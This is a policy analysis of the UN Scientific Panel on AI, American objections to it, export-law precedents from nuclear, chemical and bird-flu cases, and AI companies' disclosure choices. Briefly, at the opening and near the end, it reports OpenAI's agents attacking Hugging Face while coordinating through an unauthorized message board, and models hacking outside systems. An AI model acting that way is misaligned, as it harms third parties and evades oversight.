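The panel used one of these briefs in September to describe the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) says the brief described how the agents coordinated through an unauthorized message board. The panel can evidently report on an American developer's failure without American support, at least once the incident is public.

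The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page says that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The summary on that page does not complain that developers or the American government are withholding anything. Still, the timing problem is partly one of access, because a developer usually knows what a new model can do weeks or months before outside researchers can study it. A panel that reviews published research will tend to learn of new abilities late, even if its members can speak freely to companies. When the report came out, Bengio said policymakers "must understand these systems" to act effectively, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

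The report was meant to give governments a common starting point for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and consensus-building, and its founding resolution gave it no power over companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a Brookings briefing guide for a separate meeting later that month, presents the summer's summits as a sign that the US and China were moving further apart on AI. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, with a new annual report from the panel to inform it.

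### The American reasons and the replies

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarizes the reasons the American representative gave before the February vote. She objected "with sovereignty in mind" to the panel "as currently constituted", and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to its core missions of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

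One reply to this objection is that the panel cannot regulate. It only writes reports, which governments may ignore. Spain's representative, who had helped get the founding resolution through the Assembly, also argued that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern alone. For example, flaws that an American model finds in hospital software are present in every country that uses the software.

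The argument about core missions also fits the American record poorly. Military AI is a matter of peace and security, yet the United States voted against the 2025 texts on it. When France brought the risks of advanced AI to the Security Council in September 2026, Kratsios objected again, saying those risks were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". He also said the United States wanted its allies to share in the technology's benefits, according to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026).

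The fear of central control is more persuasive when it is about what these bodies could lead to. Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two months later, on November 23, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. An American official could fairly cite that speech as an example of this drift. But Guterres cannot impose a framework, and his term ends on December 31, so his successor would have to persuade governments to negotiate one.

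American officials also worry about Chinese and Russian influence. Ukraine, which shares the concern about Russia, supported the panel but abstained in February because of the Russian nominee. It said the nominee helped manage a leading state-owned bank and had close links to other Russian institutions. China has a seat in every UN body that includes all member states, and it used the February meeting to urge the panel to make helping developing countries central to its work.

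The panel's design limits this influence more than the designs of older scientific bodies do. Governments help set the questions for the UN's climate panel and approve its summaries for policymakers, so any determined government has a chance to obstruct. The AI panel has no such stage. Oweke recounts that developing countries wanted a modest way for governments to guide the panel, and that richer countries fervently opposed it. The richer countries largely prevailed. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that members serve in their personal capacity. One Russian nominee among 40 experts also has limited power to shape a report.

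A more specific American objection might have been that the panel's rules were too loose. The founding resolution did not specify how the panel would settle its working methods, because governments could not agree on them. Britain, which voted for the panel, asked the new members to decide how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. The United States could have voted for the panel and made the same request.

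By September 2026 the American position had few supporters among large countries. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) describes the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that development must accelerate without government ground rules. Trump had just told the Assembly to leave AI "exactly where it is". However, the United States did negotiate with China over notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement on incidents. The administration will apparently exchange some information about AI even with its main rival, as long as the two governments control the channel. A UN panel that hears directly from companies would bypass that control.

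### What the November vote was about

A count of 79 to 57 looks like a steep fall in support for the panel since February. But the Assembly's economic committee was voting on a different question on November 25. Russia had introduced a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI, and it included support for the panel and the Global Dialogue. Kommersant lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. (It also gives 42 abstentions, against 47 in accounts based on the UN's own release.)

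EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) sets out the objections:

- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.
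- Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.
- The United States said the draft favored particular technologies and approaches over others.

None of these is an objection to a scientific panel itself. Of the countries that opposed the Russian draft, only the United States and Paraguay had voted against the panel's members in February. EU governments had welcomed the panel and asked its members to protect its independence. Some may have disliked Russia leading on a text about a body meant to be independent of governments, though Ireland did not give this as a reason. Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing processes.

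The supporters had mixed motives as well. Mexico voted yes but asked countries to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the text had the support of countries that want a digital future not dictated by certain states and corporations. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Dialogue.

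The American vote is also weak evidence about the panel because the United States voted against so much else that day. It opposed a draft on trade that passed by 134 votes to 3. It also opposed one on sand and dust storms, which passed by 179 to 3, because the text referred to meetings in Tehran. The February statement is a much better guide to Washington's view of the panel. The full Assembly was due to take up the AI draft in December.

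### Whether a company may brief the panel

No American rule specifically forbids companies from briefing the UN Scientific Panel. In its February statement, the United States gave the UN its view of the panel but did not instruct companies. A written summary of test results ordinarily contains no controlled technology. The legal limits on sharing other information, such as an is-informed letter or the secrecy of nuclear weapons data, do not depend on whether the United States supports the panel.

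The Logan Act of 1799 is perhaps the closest thing in US law to a ban on private diplomacy. It forbids unauthorized Americans from dealing with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, so it is not obviously a foreign government or its agent. Prosecutors have brought only two known cases under the act, both before the Civil War, and neither ended in a conviction. A technical briefing to the panel would probably not worry a company's lawyers much.

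Companies already speak to the UN, which is the clearest evidence that they are allowed to. On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council at the meeting where Kratsios rejected new global structures. Their proposals departed from his position. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do, and for secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share newly found weaknesses. Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess the abilities of advanced models and verify each other's commitments. Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, suggested requiring developers to share full records of what their agents did.

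Altman also told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). No report of the meeting mentions an American attempt to stop the executives from speaking or to punish them afterwards. Companies have continued to appear before the Council, and in November a Microsoft executive, Frederick Humphries, told it that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack had dropped below 24 hours.

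These appearances are only limited evidence of how officials would view cooperation with the panel. The United States is a permanent member of the Security Council and regards peace and security as the UN's proper business, so a company that speaks there is using a forum Washington accepts. The executives mostly gave warnings and proposals, which carried little risk for them. A confidential briefing to the panel on an unreleased model would go to a body whose existence the administration opposes, and a developer might reasonably expect officials to mind it more than a speech.

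The panel's 40 members already include four whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, by Oweke's count. They don't represent their employers and could not hand over an employer's unpublished results without its consent, but they know what kinds of tests companies run and can help the panel work out what to ask for. Their presence also worries those who wanted a panel free of corporate influence. Oweke questions whether the panel can be free of it, since some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavorable research by their own staff.

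That concern gives the panel its own reason to be careful with private briefings. If it relied on results that only a company and a few members had seen, other scientists could not check its conclusions, and the company could choose which results to show. Published test reports avoid the export question and much of this problem. The panel is also set up to use them, since its job is to review existing research.

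No public account describes a developer refusing to help the panel because of Washington's stance. This is fairly weak evidence that none has, because a company can decline quietly or not offer anything. The White House's request about British testers also became public only through a leak. A list from the panel of what it asked developers for and what they sent would be far more informative, especially if it showed that a company had withheld something from the panel that it gave to AISI or the European Commission. Even then, Washington's view of the UN might have played no part, because the company might have preferred the British institute's security or been legally required to comply with the Commission.

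### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is separate from the UN panel's work. It grew out of a decision by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. He told the Security Council that more than 100 independent experts help write it (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). The Assembly does not vote on the report's authors. The report concentrates on the safety of the most advanced systems, while the UN panel also covers subjects such as culture and agriculture.

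The United States supported the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which experts prepared while President Biden was in office and published on January 29, 2025, nine days after he left. According to TIME, it declined to back the second edition, published in February 2026, the same month it voted against the UN panel. Together, these two decisions suggest that the administration's reluctance extends beyond the UN to at least one scientific assessment that the General Assembly does not control. But declining to back the report does not restrict what American companies may tell the experts who write it, and those experts can also use any test results that developers publish.

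## Precedents: nuclear inspectors, chemical inspectors and bird flu research

American law already lets international inspectors into private nuclear and chemical plants, although American diplomats cite sovereignty when they object to the UN's work on AI. Congress and federal agencies decided in advance what those inspectors may see and what they may take home. No such arrangements existed for two bird flu studies in 2011, and an attempt to share the details with selected scientists abroad failed.

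### Nuclear inspectors and the national security exclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive checks, or safeguards, only of countries without nuclear weapons. According to NTI (2021), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, the United States therefore has no duty to declare its nuclear activities. It signed a safeguards agreement anyway, and later an Additional Protocol that extends the agreement to mines and other places without nuclear material.

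In *22 USC 8101*, Congress describes American acceptance of the protocol as "completely voluntary" and says the United States wanted to show its commitment to nonproliferation by opening its civil nuclear industry to the inspections it asks other countries to accept. Those inspections are useful to Washington because they help the IAEA detect secret weapons programs, according to a U.S. Senate report on the protocol.

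The American protocol covers only civilian facilities. Its national security exclusion, in Article 1.b, leaves out activities with direct national security significance. The United States also decides when and where to use managed access, which means letting inspectors in while shielding sensitive equipment or information.

Congress added further limits when it implemented the protocol in 2006:

- The IAEA may not take environmental samples at a particular American site unless the President has first reported certain findings to Congress. One is that the sampling is necessary to help the agency detect undeclared nuclear work in a country without nuclear weapons (U.S. Code's *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling*).
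- American officials must accompany the inspectors at all times, and nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism may not come (U.S. Code).
- Inspectors may not examine research, patent or pricing data unless the protocol requires it (U.S. Code).
- Nothing in the law permits anyone to give the IAEA classified information or Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapon designs (U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities*).

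Inspectors also need equipment, some of which is subject to export controls. License Exception GOV, which also covers many exports to allied governments, has a paragraph on equipment for inspectors.

 The eCFR text lets exporters send "commodities or software" without a license to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or its offices in Toronto and Tokyo, and to the directorate in Luxembourg that runs safeguards for Euratom, the European nuclear body. The permission has several conditions:

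- The items must be "for official international safeguards use".
- The agency may take them to any country if it "maintains control of or otherwise safeguards" them. It must return them to one of those offices when they become obsolete or it no longer needs them.
- Shipments may come from "persons under direct contract with IAEA or Euratom", or from the Energy Department's national laboratories at the direction of the State or Energy Department.
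- BIS excludes the most sensitive items on its control list and certain encryption products.
- Nationals of countries that BIS lists as supporting terrorism may not "physically or computationally access" certain computers upgraded with hardware sent under GOV, unless BIS agrees first.

A contractor that meets these conditions doesn't have to apply to BIS for each shipment. But the paragraph does not cover technology, and BIS classified model weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS copied this wording for AI testers, the testers could receive testing software but probably not the weights.

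Some nuclear material may also leave the country without an export license. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Export of IAEA safeguards samples* exempts safeguards samples sent to the IAEA, up to a combined 100 grams of plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium-235 per facility per year.

### Chemical inspectors in private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States more tightly, because it requires every member to accept inspections. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries them out, often at private plants that make ordinary industrial chemicals and have trade secrets to protect. In the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, lawmakers set out how an inspection proceeds:

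1. For some plants, the government negotiates a facility agreement with the OPCW. It lists the areas, computers, records and samples that inspectors may examine, and those they may not. The owner can help prepare for the negotiations and, where practicable, watch them.
2. The State Department must authorize each inspection. For a routine one, it notifies the owner within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, or as soon as possible after that.
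3. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". The government can then ask a judge for a warrant, which the judge must issue promptly for a routine inspection if the application meets the act's requirements. For a challenge inspection, which another member country requests because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.
4. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, presumably so that owners need not fear that an arms inspection will end in an unrelated fine.

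Congress allowed the President to refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members no such general right, so a refusal could breach it. The President may also object to an individual inspector, and no court can review that objection.

Congress also prohibited sending samples collected in the United States to any laboratory abroad. Inspectors can still have samples analyzed at the plant or in an American laboratory. Congress did not explain the ban in the act, but a foreign laboratory might learn a company's formula or process from a sample.

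Inspectors can take knowledge out of the country more easily than samples. License Exception GOV covers controlled technology that they learn by looking at equipment or talking to staff, and lets them apply that knowledge abroad. Without it, an engineer who explained a controlled process to a foreign inspector might need a license for a deemed export. BIS requires that "the confidentiality of business information is strictly protected", and it excludes the samples from the exception.

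If an inspector leaks their secrets, owners can sue the US government for compensation, and once they make a basic case, the government has to disprove it. If a court finds the government liable, the act requires sanctions of at least ten years against the inspector responsible and any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. AI developers that let in foreign testers have no comparable guarantee from the US government.

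### Two bird flu studies and a plan to share them

In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team at the University of Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier led the other in Rotterdam. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections by February 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Kawaoka submitted his paper to the British journal *Nature*, and Fouchier submitted his to the American journal *Science*, so both papers had to cross a border before publication.

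The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. It had never given such advice before, according to its *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012).

Health officials and flu researchers abroad had good reason to want the missing details, because they could use them to look for the same mutations in wild viruses. The board therefore urged the government to set up a secure way to share the details with people who had a legitimate need. The journals' editors would consider shortened papers only if such a channel existed.

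### Why no channel opened

Export control was one obstacle, because the two teams lost the exclusion for fundamental research when they agreed to restrict the details, according to GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012).

The details then became unpublished technology for manipulating a pathogen on the Commerce Control List. Showing them to a foreign scientist in the United States without a license could bring criminal penalties of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, as the BIS biologist Orr explains in *How not to “run afowl” of deemed export regulations*. A network of vetted scientists in many countries would have needed a great many licenses or a new exception.

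The board had the same problem at its own meeting in March 2012. Foreign experts there could read the revised papers only after the American and Dutch governments had issued export licenses, and they had to return their printed copies.

Somebody would also have had to decide which findings to restrict, store them, check everyone who asked to see them and punish leaks. Experts convened by the World Health Organization in February 2012 favored full publication, partly out of concern for the supply of virus samples. Countries that provide samples expect a share of the benefits from research on them, and some might have stopped sending samples if they could not see the results.

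Accounts differ on how firmly the government ruled out sharing the details with only some people. Michael Imperiale, a board member, said officials told the board that "various legal and security impediments" made this impossible. In its later report, the board wrote that officials had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking. The Department of Health and Human Services eventually rejected the idea as infeasible for these two papers.

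Selective sharing was probably still possible under export law, since officials issued licenses for the March meeting. But each new reader raised a legal problem, and nobody had built the rest of the system needed for selective sharing.

### How the papers came to be published

At the March meeting, the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's methods and data after further revision. One reason was that there was no channel for sharing the details selectively, so the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The majority also found that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials track the virus, according to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority also feared that withholding the papers would damage international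 cooperation against flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would directly help someone misuse the research.

A classified briefing also influenced the result. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, described it at the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing *Biological Security* (2012). After the briefing, many members believed that publishing the papers in full would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse and that withholding them would have undesirable political consequences. Keim said they had to take the assessment largely on faith, because the evidence behind it was more highly classified than the briefing.

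The American government accepted the board's advice, but Fouchier still needed a Dutch export license before he could submit his revised paper. The Netherlands granted it in late April, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reports. Both journals then published their papers. They had waited voluntarily, and no American agency could legally have forced them to. *Nature* announced that in future it would not consider removing key details or limiting access to selected readers.

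American export law had made it harder to share the research with a few trusted scientists than to publish it. The board still wanted a secure channel for limited sharing, and warned that research too dangerous to publish would probably emerge very soon.

### How AI compares

An AI developer with a dangerous finding would face a similar choice. If its model produced a method for making a virus more contagious, the developer could need a license to send that method confidentially to a foreign health agency. The flu dispute is a precedent for hazardous findings like this, but not for test scores or most of the other evidence that testers and international panels want.

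| | Nuclear | Chemical | Bird flu | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a treaty? | Yes, but the US accepts inspections voluntarily | Yes, with compulsory inspections | None requiring the authors to share their results | None that lets an international body inspect developers |
| Is permission standing or case by case? | Standing for safeguards equipment and samples of nuclear material, case by case for environmental sampling | Standing for what inspectors learn, case by case for each inspection | Case by case for restricted details | Usually no license needed, case by case under an order or informal request |
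| Who decides? | US officials, with the President deciding on environmental sampling | The State Department, a judge if the owner refuses, and the President on security grounds | Export officials for restricted sharing, authors and journals for publication | The developer, unless BIS or the White House intervenes |
| What may leave the country? | Approved equipment, software and small samples, but no secrets | Knowledge from the inspection, but no samples | Restricted details under license, and anything published | Scores, and ordinarily weights, but less under an order like the one in June |

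The chemical arrangement is the closest model for AI, because it deals with private companies' secrets and lets inspectors learn from a site without taking samples away. A developer could similarly keep a model's weights on its own servers, let foreign testers use the model there, and let them take their results home. The US government could attend the tests, as it does inspections of chemical plants, and the parties could agree beforehand which logs and documents would be off limits.

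### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear and chemical rules rely on tracking physical things. The IAEA can return equipment, and a regulator can count grams of plutonium. A tester who returned a file of model weights could have kept a perfect copy, so a rule like GOV's return requirement would offer little protection. This is a good reason to treat weights more strictly than chemical samples. It applies less when testers get a login instead of the weights, although they could still copy dangerous answers.

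AI evidence also goes out of date much faster. A chemical plant may run the same process for years, so a facility agreement can remain useful for a long time. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026. The flu board alone took about four months between its first and second recommendations. An AI agreement would have to cover a developer's future models, because one that covered only a named model could be obsolete by the time both sides signed it.

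A national security exclusion could also do more damage in AI. Chemical inspectors mainly check whether a plant's activities match its declarations, and they can do that without learning how to make a weapon. AI testers often want to measure hacking ability, which officials consider sensitive. If a future agreement excluded everything of "direct national security significance", as the nuclear protocol does, it might exclude the most valuable tests. Negotiators could reduce this problem by protecting attack methods while allowing testers to report scores.

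The United States also benefited from accepting nuclear and chemical inspections, because other countries accepted them too. The UN Scientific Panel has no power to inspect Chinese developers, so American officials cannot expect the same benefit from helping it.

BIS could give foreign AI testers a standing permission without a treaty by adding a paragraph to License Exception GOV. The paragraph would name the eligible institutes, require them to protect what they received, and cover technology as well as software. This would reduce developers' doubt about ordinary transfers, but a letter like the one Anthropic received could still override it. The military-intelligence rule behind that letter blocks nearly all license exceptions, so BIS would have to amend that rule too. The change to GOV would also have no effect on an informal request from the White House.

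## What companies decided without instruction

The US government can stop an American developer from sharing evidence, but the developer may not want to share it anyway. Companies have made many disclosure decisions without any known US order or request. Those decisions are the best available guide to what companies would do if officials took no interest.

### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but that the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

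The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as the first signatories. The slightly later list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI.

Developers that signed the declaration commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The declaration does not specify who should receive this information, when, or in how much detail.

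Under the commitment on outside testing, developers will support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The signatories did not agree on who counts as qualified or whether testing should happen before a model is released. A developer that already lets American officials test its models first could call that an existing arrangement and make Britain's AISI wait.

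Signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as test results. No one is assigned to decide which findings are sensitive. OpenAI and Anthropic already consult the US government about which cryptography findings are sensitive.

The wording on incidents is weaker still. The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information and giving early warning, but in the detailed text they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, losses of control over AI and signs of serious harm to come. They will explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the declaration sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

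OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made an international promise about evidence, although their own government had not. This is only a weak sign of independence, because the promise requires little of them and no American objection to it has become public. A developer could keep every commitment in the declaration and still ask the US government before admitting a foreign tester.

### The White House accord and its signatories

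Six weeks earlier, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outsider assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee receives the reports. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

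Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so foreign governments that want evidence gain little from it. The accord suggests that the administration was content to leave much of AI oversight to the companies. Yet only five days before the signing, Politico reported the White House request to hold new models back from AISI.

The two documents attracted different companies:

| Company | White House accord, September 29 | Paris Call, November 9 |
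|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Did not sign |

Deference to Washington is not the only possible explanation for Google's and Meta's choices in this table. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the White House accord and circulated the draft, so his decision to sign it is unsurprising. Meta had also declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, while Google signed it, although both companies had the same government to please.

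Microsoft did not sign the accord, although its chief executive attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Microsoft has a great deal of government business, so depending on the government does not always make a company follow its lead.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic has also imposed limits that export law did not require. By 2025 it already refused to serve customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but some Chinese companies kept using its models through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic moved to end this access in September 2025. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organization whose ownership subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever the organization operates. This includes companies that are more than 50 percent owned, directly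 or indirectly, by companies based in those places. For example, a software company in Singapore with a majority owner in Beijing would lose access.

BIS had no general rule against serving such a customer, but Anthropic gave several reasons for refusing. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a foreign subsidiary may be unable to resist. These customers could use Anthropic's models to build applications for hostile armed forces, or train competing models on their output. Anthropic also gave a reason that was commercial as well as strategic, the risk that these customers would compete with trusted companies in the United States and allied countries.

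Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) cites an Anthropic executive who put the revenue lost to the policy in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A commentator quoted by the Daily Tribune (2025) called the policy the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company.

Anthropic seems to have restricted Chinese-controlled customers because it agreed with the government's aim, not simply to please officials. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for technology sanctions on China, and the company used its announcement of the restrictions to ask for strong export controls. A few months later, it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models and accepted the consequences.

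Anthropic's ban restricts access to its models but does not stop the company from sending test results to anyone. It would not cover the UN Scientific Panel, because no Chinese company owns the panel. But a panel member could not use Anthropic's models from China, even if BIS allowed it.

Similarly, Anthropic initially limited Mythos to a small group of organizations, and no order or request is known to have prompted that decision.

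### What developers leave out of their public reports

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on voluntary disclosure. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how the company builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each answer independently, and the companies could then dispute the results.

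The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of that fall may be because the researchers replaced 55 questions, made others stricter and added companies they had not scored before. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

For an outside tester, the answers about capabilities and risks matter most:

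| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, published when the model came out | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Which outside parties it hired to assess risks | 5 |
| How well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

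The last row affects how reliable the first is, because a model that saw the test questions in training may score high without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the few companies that published risk results and evidence about their safeguards. They were much less open about training, and neither disclosed anything the researchers asked about computing power. Only IBM and Writer, another American company, published how much computation they had used in training. Outsiders would therefore usually have had to estimate whether a model exceeded the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold.

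These results show little sign of US government influence. The researchers assessed the companies' main models as of May 2025 and finished scoring that December, months before the first known White House objection to who could use a model. The AI Diffusion Rule did not restrict test results. The scores also came out before the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report.

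American companies also behaved very differently from one another. IBM scored 95, Anthropic was in the mid-40s, OpenAI scored 35, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan and colleagues conclude that the companies' own choices explain much of the variation. The French company Mistral was in the bottom group with xAI and Midjourney, so a developer can be secretive without encouragement from the US government.

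IBM is an imperfect comparison, however. It estimated that one of its models cost $10 million in total, and officials are unlikely to worry much about a model that size. A company with a stronger model has more to lose by publishing its methods and may have better safety reasons for keeping them secret. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very high one.

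The index also covers only public disclosure. OpenAI gave AISI models before release while publishing little about how it trained them, and another company could publish details of its training but give AISI no access before release.

More recent cases suggest that developers still keep important safety information to themselves. In spring 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before AISI could properly test the repaired safeguards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. There is no sign that the government had asked OpenAI to keep those warnings private.

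### The companies' reasons

Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted did not take part, including Microsoft, which declined. One company said its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another argued that this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses. Anthropic and Google cited security for withholding some information, but both were willing to describe how they protect their weights from theft. The researchers suggest other motives that companies may be less eager to state. Publishing the results of risk tests could help people who later sue over harm from a model. Details of training data could help authors and publishers in copyright cases, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Companies may also regard their computing power as a competitive advantage and prefer not to reveal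 how they use it.

Most of these reasons would also apply to a request from an American university, a British institute or a UN panel. A confidentiality agreement could address some of them, particularly concern about trade secrets. It would do less to ease the fear of lawsuits, because a court may be able to order a company to hand over a report it had shared in confidence.

### Complying before anyone asks

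A company's decision is its own if it would have made the same decision had officials not cared. Outsiders cannot observe what a company would have done in that case, and a company that depends on the government has reason to guess what officials want and do it before they ask. Such anticipatory compliance leaves no order or request to find.

American developers depend on the federal government. They sell to its agencies, they may need export licenses, and officials have reviewed the lists of customers who get their newest models early. They also saw what happened to Anthropic in June 2026. These pressures could have led a developer to later decline to offer a model to a foreign tester, even if nobody had told it to.

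Observers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a government request for something a company already intended to do. A company that wants to keep its results private might even welcome the request, because it can blame Washington for an unpopular decision. Officials may prefer to say that companies decide for themselves. Neither side's public statements are therefore very reliable, and both motives may be present at once, as they may have been when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

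### Evidence that would separate choice from permission

Internal records would be the best evidence of whether a developer decided for its own reasons. If they showed that it had rejected a foreign tester because of cost or poor security, and did not mention the government's likely reaction, that would suggest it had. Dates alone would help less, because a developer that decided before the government made any request could still have been anticipating the government's reaction.

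Comparing recipients could also help show why a company withheld results. A company that refuses them to everyone, including CAISI, is probably protecting its own interests. If it shares them with American testers but not with equally secure testers in an allied country, nationality is the more likely reason. The comparison works only if the testers are otherwise similar. AISI lost control of a hacking test in July, so it is a poor match for an American body that has had no such incident.

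In October 2026, the administration dropped its objection to early British testing, which offers another way to judge whether the objection influenced Anthropic. If Anthropic gives AISI its next major model before release and AISI's security has not changed in the meantime, the objection probably mattered. Continued refusal would be harder to interpret, since the company might have its own reasons or might doubt that the new policy will last.

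Employees may already know what their companies decided without instruction. Governments that signed the Paris Call promised whistleblowers confidential channels, but only for concerns about "systemic risks". An employee who knew that a company had withheld test results to avoid annoying the White House would have to argue that withholding them concealed such a risk.
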